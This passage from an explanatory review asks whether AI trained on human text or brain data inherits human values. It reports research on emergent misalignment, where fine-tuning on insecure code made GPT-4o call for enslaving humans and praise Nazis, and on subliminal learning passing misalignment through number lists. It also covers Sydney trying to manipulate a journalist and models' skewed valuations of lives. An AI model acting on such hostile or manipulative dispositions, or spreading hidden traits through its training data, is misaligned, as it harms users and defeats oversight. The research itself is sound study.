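This is still encouraging for a developer who wants an AI to be kind and has examples of kindness to give it. However, the ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and each was an average over several people, so the agents learned a rough consensus rather than any one person's values. The experiment also held each agent's representations fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes its representations, perhaps for the worse.

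### Could brain data make AI safer?

Some neuroscientists hope to use results like these to make AI systems safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean, and cooperate. The paper attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and examines eight ways to transfer some of them to AI. One is to build models of the senses that are as robust as the senses themselves. Another is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, so that they represent the world more like we do and need fewer examples to learn what we want.

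The obvious objection is that people are often dangerous. Mineault and colleagues discuss war, prejudice and how easily people can be manipulated, and agree that a direct copy of a human brain would reproduce our faults as well as our strengths. They propose copying traits like robust perception and the capacity to cooperate while leaving out what makes people harmful. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* makes the case more briefly. It recalls how in 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney told a journalist that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney had learned from text written by people, so human origins do not guarantee good behaviour.

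To select the good parts, researchers must know which parts those are. Mineault and colleagues admit that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter most for safety, and the article in The Transmitter concedes that researchers understand many of the relevant abilities poorly. Some abilities, such as the understanding of other people that the nurse and the swindler both need, may also be hard to classify as safe or unsafe.

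Some evidence counts against the idea that copying the brain's representations would make perception more robust. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, developed a way to run adversarial attacks directly on the activity of neurons in monkeys. They concluded that the representations of networks trained to resist such attacks may already be as robust as the corresponding ones in a primate's brain. If so, whatever protects people from being fooled by small changes to an image may lie in later processing, and fitting a network to neurons like these won't necessarily transfer that protection. This doesn't contradict the improvement that Dapello and colleagues found, because a network with little robustness can gain from imitating a brain even if other training would have worked as well.

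Brain data might also make AI systems more capable without making them safer. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. But Merlin and Toneva found that brain tuning improved language models' performance on linguistic tests. Better language skills could make a model safer if it misunderstands fewer requests, but they would be just as useful for writing fraudulent emails.

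Of the eight proposals, inferring the brain's own loss and reward functions bears most directly on values. It means working out what the brain optimizes instead of copying how it represents the world. The experiments on IT and the language network can't do this, because those areas mostly process what someone sees or reads. Researchers would need to record from people's reward circuits during real decisions, such as whether to give up some of their own money to help a stranger. They could then fit one network to those recordings and another to shuffled versions, and compare how often each network helps when helping means giving something up.

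## Training on the same human text

Researchers who fine-tune a network on brain recordings are trying to give it something of a person's mind. In 2023 Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, argued that AI developers were already doing this on an enormous scale by training language models on human writing, which carries traces of people's thoughts. If he is right, these models resemble us mainly because of their training text, and we should expect them to have human habits of thought and perhaps human values.

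### Language models as copies of their authors

Cannell compares pretraining to distillation, a way of copying a network without access to its weights. An engineer records a "teacher" network's outputs for many inputs, then trains a "student" network to reproduce them. For an input x, the student's loss is

L = −Σ p_teacher(y | x) · ln p_student(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The loss is lowest when the student gives every output the same probability as the teacher does. Pretraining a language model works in much the same way, with human writers as the teacher.

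Cannell was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. On Cannell's reading, Yudkowsky thought human minds occupied a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds, so an AI would almost certainly fall outside that part. Cannell replied that the size of the space is irrelevant if training aims at the human part. He pointed out that, like people, language models were susceptible to flattery and priming, and that the models of the time struggled to multiply long numbers.

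He had made a similar argument about values in an earlier discussion. He described long-term goals as concepts that people learn mostly from their culture, and he expected an AI trained on human culture to pick its goals from the wide range that people already have. In his view, truly alien values would require an alien culture with its own history.

But the human range is very wide. Cannell's opponent in that discussion mentioned a man trying to set a record for bathing in ice water, and there are far worse examples in history. The opponent also thought developers could produce goals outside the range by building in a reward that no person has, such as a rise in the developer's bank balance. Cannell agreed that such an agent's innate drives would be unlike ours, but thought curiosity and a general desire for influence would still explain most of what it did. He also accepted that empathy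 depends partly on innate circuitry, which developers would have to add deliberately. So he did not conclude that AI trained on human text would be safe by default.

### Predicting people without being like them

The post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives the main objection, that a system can predict a process well without working in a similar way. A tide table predicts the height of the sea by adding up a few dozen regular waves, but the calculation doesn't resemble the way water moves. Similarly, a language model could learn which mistakes people make without making them for the same reasons.

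Language models also have quirks of their own. In early 2023, users found that GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings, including the username of a prolific Reddit user. When asked to repeat that name, it answered "distribute". The likely cause is that the name had its own entry in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of 50,000 word fragments, but hardly ever appeared in its training text. People don't learn to read from such a list, so they don't make this mistake.

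Still, the tide table works because tides are simple, whereas human writing is so varied that no model could memorise what people will say in every situation. A model that has to predict a new argument may need to work through something like the argument itself. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, note that language models are arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. They think that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" need a better argument. That seems fair, since we can know what a system learned to do without knowing how it does it.

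Values raise a separate problem, because a language model has millions of teachers who want different things. Ideally, it would predict the next word w by weighing up who might be writing:

p(w | text) = Σ P(author i | text) · p_i(w | text)

Suppose that 10% of letters with a certain friendly opening come from swindlers, and that the next line of one such letter urges the reader to keep the matter secret. If that request is 20 times as common in swindlers' letters as in honest ones, the odds that a swindler is writing rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. A language model should now mostly predict what a swindler would write. If the text then turns out to be a police leaflet about fraud, the model should switch to predicting what the police would write. To predict well, it has to capture how both the swindler and the police officer think, but the training loss does not reward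 it for sharing the aims of either.

This suggests that distillation should transfer shared abilities more reliably than aims. Nearly every author uses grammar and knows that dropped glasses break, so a model can learn both from almost all of the training text. But authors disagree about what is worth wanting, and a good predictor has to represent their different views. Some text also depends on very little human thought. To predict a table of rainfall measurements, a model has to learn more about the weather than about the person who typed the table.

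### One transformer, two internets

Max H imagined one transformer trained on the human internet and another trained on an alien internet. Even if both start with the same random weights and use the same learning rule to predict the next word, only the first will learn to finish a recipe for lentil soup or guess why a bride is crying. If aliens apologise by insulting each other, the second will learn to predict insults after an accident.

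Like Millidge, Cannell can accept this, because he thinks the data make the difference. Nobody can test that view by training a network on an alien internet, but researchers have trained similar networks on data far from ordinary human experience and compared them with people's brains.

Parra used three transformers trained on protein sequences. Like the text models in the comparison, they had learned to fill in missing items, in their case amino acids. The brain recordings came from six people reading 243 sentences in one part of the passage experiment that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. None of the protein models had a brain score above 0.03. The 16 text models scored between 0.23 and 0.65, and the highest score came from OPT, a model with 2.7 billion weights.

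So the architecture and the general task of filling gaps were not enough to produce the match. But the protein models were at a severe disadvantage, because their vocabularies of amino acids can barely represent an English sentence. Someone who speaks only Finnish might also respond little to the meaning of English sentences, but would have much the same sort of mind as an English speaker. A fairer test would use models that had all learned English, but from text about very different subjects.

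Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, ran a better-controlled experiment on vision. They trained three copies of the same 300-million-weight network from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from photographs of the kind people take, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. The researchers then compared the networks with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography recordings from four, made while they looked at everyday pictures.

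Training made all three networks more brain-like. The network trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest scores, both in V1 and in a part of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions. The other two partly matched early visual areas, which makes sense because cells and coastlines also have edges and textures, though they don't look like everyday scenes. An alien's photographs might likewise be enough to teach a network something close to the early stages of human vision.

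The comparison somewhat favours the network trained on ordinary photographs, since the test pictures resembled its training data. In a way this is Cannell's point, because people's brains have also spent a lifetime seeing such scenes. But none of the three networks had to make choices, so they had no values to compare.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, those trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, human text may not be essential for human-like concepts. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, sentences and photographs are shadows cast by the same outside world.

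To test this, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten pictures that the vision network treated as most similar to it and the ten captions that the language model treated as most similar. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

s = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

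Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision networks. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that the most capable ones resembled each other most.

They suggest three causes. A network that must do many tasks has fewer ways to succeed, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones. They also work out what some networks would converge on in an idealised world. For networks that learn which things occur together, the similarity between two things a and b should approach

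ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. Suppose knives and forks each appear in 1% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes. If they actually do so in 0.5%, the formula gives ln 50, or about 3.9. As long as every scene has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and text contain the same co-occurrences, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this with colours. Both text and images gave an arrangement of colours close to the one people perceive.

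But the highest overlap between language and vision was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or an important difference. They also admit that some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to put into a picture.

### How much do the networks really share?

Several teams have since questioned the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. Some similarity measures rise when networks have more units, even if their activity is unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by coincidence.

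Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then finding the score τ that the mismatched data rarely exceeded. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. After the correction, the correlation with language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart all the items are. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

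Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have just a few other vehicles to be near, so those become its neighbours in both networks. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among so many items, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision network, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Pairs of vision networks, or pairs of language models, still agreed well in the larger collections.

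The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Vision and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent language models also fell short of the trend that Huh and colleagues found, at least when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks converge on a wider set of relations between items, even if the distances between items differ. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this result mostly reflects agreement on each item's single nearest neighbour. They also traced the loss of the CKA trend partly to the correction for picking the best layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores still tended to rise with language model size.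 In their view, the critics disagree partly because some of their tests are stricter than others, and it remains open whether whole representations converge.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains, arguing that if they share the common representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match them better. Raugel and colleagues found higher brain scores in larger networks, though the average correlation rose only from 0.096 to 0.107 between their smallest and second-largest sizes. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared language models and found that size did not reliably predict how well they matched brains.

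### Facts about values

Even if the hypothesis is completely right, it isn't clear that the networks are converging on "reality". *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics supports convergence only on statistics about which things occur together in the data. *An Ontology of Representations* describes what the networks share as the statistical signature of the world at a human scale. That would give some reason to hope that AI will share our concepts, but it depends on people continuing to supply the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that two networks can have similar internal structures that represent different things.

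Huh and colleagues do not discuss values, but their argument covers facts about values, because these are also facts about the world. A network with an accurate model of reality would represent the fact that people condemn cruelty and admire courage, and probably also how opinions differ between a monastery and a trading floor, but a system can represent a value without acting on it.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that values should converge too. He reasons that values are built out of concepts, so if the need to function well shapes a mind's concepts, it might also shape its values. He imagines octopuses that invent transformers. They would first need factories, trade and a world economy, which would require cooperation on a huge scale, and he expects that cooperation to give them reasonably human values.

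Viteri plausibly argues that successful societies need some way to cooperate. But ants cooperate in enormous numbers without anything like human rights, and Viteri mentions a possible civilisation that coordinates perfectly to make paperclips. He also expects the pressure towards good values to act slowly, so an AI might become powerful before it became wise, kill people, and only later regret it.

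### Values in models trained on human text

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave language models questions from American opinion polls. Models that had only been pretrained tended to answer more like people with lower incomes. Models further trained on human ratings moved towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. Models trained on human text therefore do not all absorb the same opinions.

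More recent models have similar political leanings. *IssueBench* (2025), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing on 212 political issues. Different models' answers slanted in very similar ways, and on a subset of the issues they were closer to the opinions of US Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Shared training text could explain the similarity, but so could similar fine-tuning by companies with similar staff and customers.

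Psychologists have found that people's values are correlated in regular ways. For instance, people who care a lot about helping others tend to care less about having power over them. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025), Naama Rozen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models. The match with people depended on the prompt, and became close when the researchers asked the model to answer as someone who held a particular value, and repeated this for different values. The models had evidently learned how values go together in a population. We'd expect this of any good predictor of many people, and it doesn't show which of those people, if any, the model resembles when nobody assigns it a role.

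*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for preferences that belong to the models themselves. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a number of lives, and repeatedly made models choose between two of them. They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their formula, the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

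where μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x scores one point higher than y and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Those choices were also more consistent, so a larger model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues thought might come from shared training data.

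Few people would defend some of these preferences. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If models learn such preferences from human text, training on that text does not guarantee values that people endorse.

However, the method forces the model to choose one of two options. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that slight changes in how researchers ask can alter models' apparent values. When they allowed a neutral answer to such comparisons of lives, GPT-4o usually chose it. A forced choice can reveal a slight tendency without showing that the model would act on it if it could treat the two lives equally.

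Stated values can also differ from choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues asked models how far they agreed with a value, then had them choose between actions that did or did not reflect it. The models' answers often did not match their choices. People are inconsistent in this way too, but the mismatch makes a questionnaire a poor substitute for observing what a model does. All of these studies also have trouble separating the effects of human text from those of developers' further training, which most of the models had gone through and which can change their values.

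### Centaur

Ordinary text contains only indirect evidence of how people choose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on more than 10 million actual choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts choices in these experiments much as Maia predicts human chess moves. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, and it still did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story.

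One of the experiments, the two-step task, shows what such a match involves. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first ship makes one of its rare trips to the second planet, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats what worked will pick the first ship again, while someone who thinks about how the ships travel will pick the second, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Most people do some of each, in different proportions.

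Centaur reproduced this spread of strategies when it played the task by itself. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), its average loss when predicting real participants' choices was 0.51. This corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

The same paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where the ships will go. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) broadens the criticism, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method would work on almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind produced them.

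We can conclude little from the lack of an explicit mechanism, since nobody wrote one into people's brains either. A network may have learned a mechanism that researchers haven't found, and they would have to examine its internal workings to check. Tests outside the usual range of human behaviour give stronger evidence that Centaur works differently from people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Centaur seems to have learned what people choose in many experiments without acquiring all of the constraints, such as limited memory, that lead them to choose it.

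Centaur's predictions also do not reveal any aims of its own. It predicts cautious or reckless choices depending on how the participant in the record it is given behaved.

### Same data, different random seed

Two models with the same architecture and training text can still differ in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. Each run began with the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small new output layer.

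The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs that use the same words in different roles. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer saw the doctor. On pairs like this, some copies got every answer wrong, while the best got 66% right.

The training examples rarely forced a copy to choose between checking whether the sentences share words and working out who did what to whom. Both rules usually give the right answer, so a copy could rely on either and get almost the same score, and the random seed was enough to determine which one it used.

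BERT is small and old by current standards, and later work on pretraining is more reassuring. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia language models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, although a few runs turned out quite differently. The largest model had only 410 million weights, and the researchers mainly tested language and general ability rather than anything like values.

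Shi and colleagues studied the question in much simpler networks, where they could prove what would happen. In one of these, the training procedure determined whether the distances between items matched across separate runs. Several of their predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, so there is still no reliable theory of which features will be the same in every run.

The seed might affect a model's values in the same way. In most conversations, the honest answer also pleases the user, so one copy might learn to be honest and another to please people. Developers might notice the difference only if they tested both copies with a user who wanted praise for a hopeless business plan.

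## Small changes to one network that change its values

Two models trained from different random seeds differ in almost all their weights, which makes it hard to tell which differences affect their values. Fine-tuning allows a much closer comparison, because researchers can train a model a little further and compare it with an untouched copy. The two have the same architecture and pretraining and nearly the same weights, so if structural similarity guaranteed similar values, these two models should have similar values.

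The change can be very small. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning, developers freeze a table of weights W₀ and train only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A is a table with only r rows, B is a table with only r columns, and α scales the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction with r = 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% as many as W₀.

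### A reward with the wrong sign

An early example was an accident at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People looked at four continuations of each passage and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise

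R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from ordinary English. If it came to favour a continuation ten times as strongly as before, the penalty would be β ln 10, or about 2.3β. Without this term, the model could earn high scores with incoherent text.

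During one run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest possible scores while the penalty still kept its English fluent. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the penalty would have become a bonus. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

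This is close to a real case of the spiteful system with the reversed readout. The reward model still represented what people liked, and training used that representation to find what they disliked. A different sign in a program was enough to make the language model offensive, without new architecture or pretraining. However, the model had learned what its mistaken reward encouraged, so the accident doesn't show whether fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour also produces others.

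### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a small change to a network can change its values, an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for a flaw, and the answers didn't mention it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

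It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked harmless questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, recommended crimes or praised Nazi ideology. The researchers scored 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's answers. They call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

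The rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate in the original work was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate also varied between models. On the eight questions, it was about 50% in GPT-4.1 but close to zero in weaker models.

Betley and colleagues used three controls to find out what caused the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either, since the model obeyed bad users but did not become hostile to ordinary ones. The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user openly ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security, and this did not produce similar misalignment. The model therefore seems to have learned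 something from the intention that the examples implied, because providing flawed code for a lesson is helpful in a way that slipping it into a beginner's program is not.

That explanation may not hold for every model. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and found the reverse of the original pattern. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

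Safety training isn't necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained, and it too gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code. But it answered every question with a program, so it was hard to tell whether an answer was hostile or just more bad code.

### Characters inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what had changed inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset produced broad misalignment. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

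Wang and colleagues compared activity before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's representation, so researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature by adding or subtracting that direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on their test questions, then added each one to the original GPT-4o. They identified ten that strongly affected misalignment.

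The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

This suggests why the damage spreads. A pretrained model already represents many kinds of writer, so when developers train it on bad advice, it can lower its loss by strengthening its representation of someone who gives bad advice. In human writing, such characters also tend to lie, threaten and sneer, so the model learns to do the same. In a related experiment, OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering, for producing insecure code. The model sometimes wrote in these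 thoughts that it had a "bad boy persona".

Anthropic's researchers developed a simpler way to find such directions in 2025, which they call persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers record the model's activity while it displays the trait and while it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

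v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

They change the model's behaviour by replacing its activity h with h + αv as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. They can also measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along v, which could reveal a change in character before users notice it. Betley and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adding or subtracting such vectors can alter emergent misalignment, both during and after training.

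Later work tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the Qwen model on identical answers after one of two introductions, which described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Any difference in the model's activity therefore had to come from the introduction. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

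Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the directions contribute to misalignment, but it comes from a single model, and removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The misalignment may have disappeared because the fine-tuning failed, rather than because the model learned to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned more broadly.

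Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text associated with the features that controlled misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

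If this account is right, it partly supports Jacob Cannell's claim that models trained on human writing stay within the range of human minds. The fine-tuned GPT-4o began to sound like a villain, often a clichéd one, rather than developing an alien goal. But staying within the human range offers little protection when a few thousand examples can move a model from one end to the other. Human-like concepts may even make the damage worse, because a network without a concept of villains might have learned only to write bad code.

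### Is it really a change of character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this account treats the model too much like a person. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's representations. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would later get misaligned answers.

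Models instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern with distance. A fine-tuned model therefore behaves badly mainly on questions that resemble its training, by the model's own measure of resemblance, rather than being evil everywhere.

Li and colleagues also showed that the form of the examples matters. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Inside one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

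These findings are evidence against a single villain feature explaining every case. They are less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who had already found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features and produced different kinds of misconduct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this variety across eight models and 13 datasets, measuring behaviours such as deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. When the researchers kept the requests from 12 of the datasets but trained models on good answers, the models hardly became misaligned.

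Both explanations depend on structure that the model learned before fine-tuning. They differ on whether this structure is best described as a set of characters or as a map of which requests are alike. Both probably matter, since fine-tuning could strengthen a reckless character mainly in the contexts where it was rewarded.

The change also appears easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A model that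 passes a test after a little corrective training may therefore still be easy to make misaligned again.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Emergent misalignment shows that two models can have nearly the same weights and very different values. Another 2025 finding shows that closely matched weights can also cause two models to share a trait, even though one of them was never directly trained to have it.

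Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything other than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that had not been told it loved owls had no comparable effect.

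The researchers call this subliminal learning, and it can pass on misalignment as well as a liking for owls. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed any answers containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from models that weren't misaligned. Training on a misaligned model's correct solutions to school maths problems also passed on misalignment, even after another model had screened the solutions for anything suspicious.

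When Cloud and colleagues trained one model on numbers generated by a different model, the trait usually failed to transfer. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights. Showing the numbers to a model in its prompt, without changing its weights, also failed to transfer the trait. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls, we would expect other capable models to detect it.

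A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights. The teacher takes a small training step, Δθ_T, that makes it like owls more. The student then takes a small step, Δθ_S, to make its outputs more like the teacher's on some unrelated task. Under the usual measures of error,

Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the task. Unless the sum is exactly zero, a small enough step also improves the student on whatever the teacher was learning.

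A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose the first weight alone determines the model's preference for owls, and the sum of both weights determines the number it outputs. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1), so both output 2. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly moves it to (1.1, 1), so it now outputs 2.1. Training the student to output 2.1 as well raises each of its weights by 0.05, because both affect the number equally. The student ends up at (1.05, 1.05), with a stronger preference for owls, even though it was trained only on the number.

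Now suppose the student starts at (3, 0). It outputs 3 and the target is 2.1, so training lowers both weights by 0.45, which weakens its preference for owls. The teacher's new preference for owls still affects the target slightly, but training mostly corrects for the student's different starting point.

Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained a teacher on digits. They then trained a student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs in response to random noise. When the student started with the teacher's initial weights, it became good at recognising digits without training on any. A student with the same architecture but different initial weights did not become good at it unless the researchers first trained it to imitate the teacher's initial behaviour, and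 this worked less well than sharing the initial weights.

### How much kinship does it take?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher model to love a certain animal affects it much like adding a single direction to its activity. This direction makes the teacher praise the animal, but also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to that model. A student built from the same model can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar direction, so it learns to love the animal too. The direction for the same animal would affect numbers differently in a different model, so a student built from that model wouldn't pick up the preference by copying the teacher's numbers.

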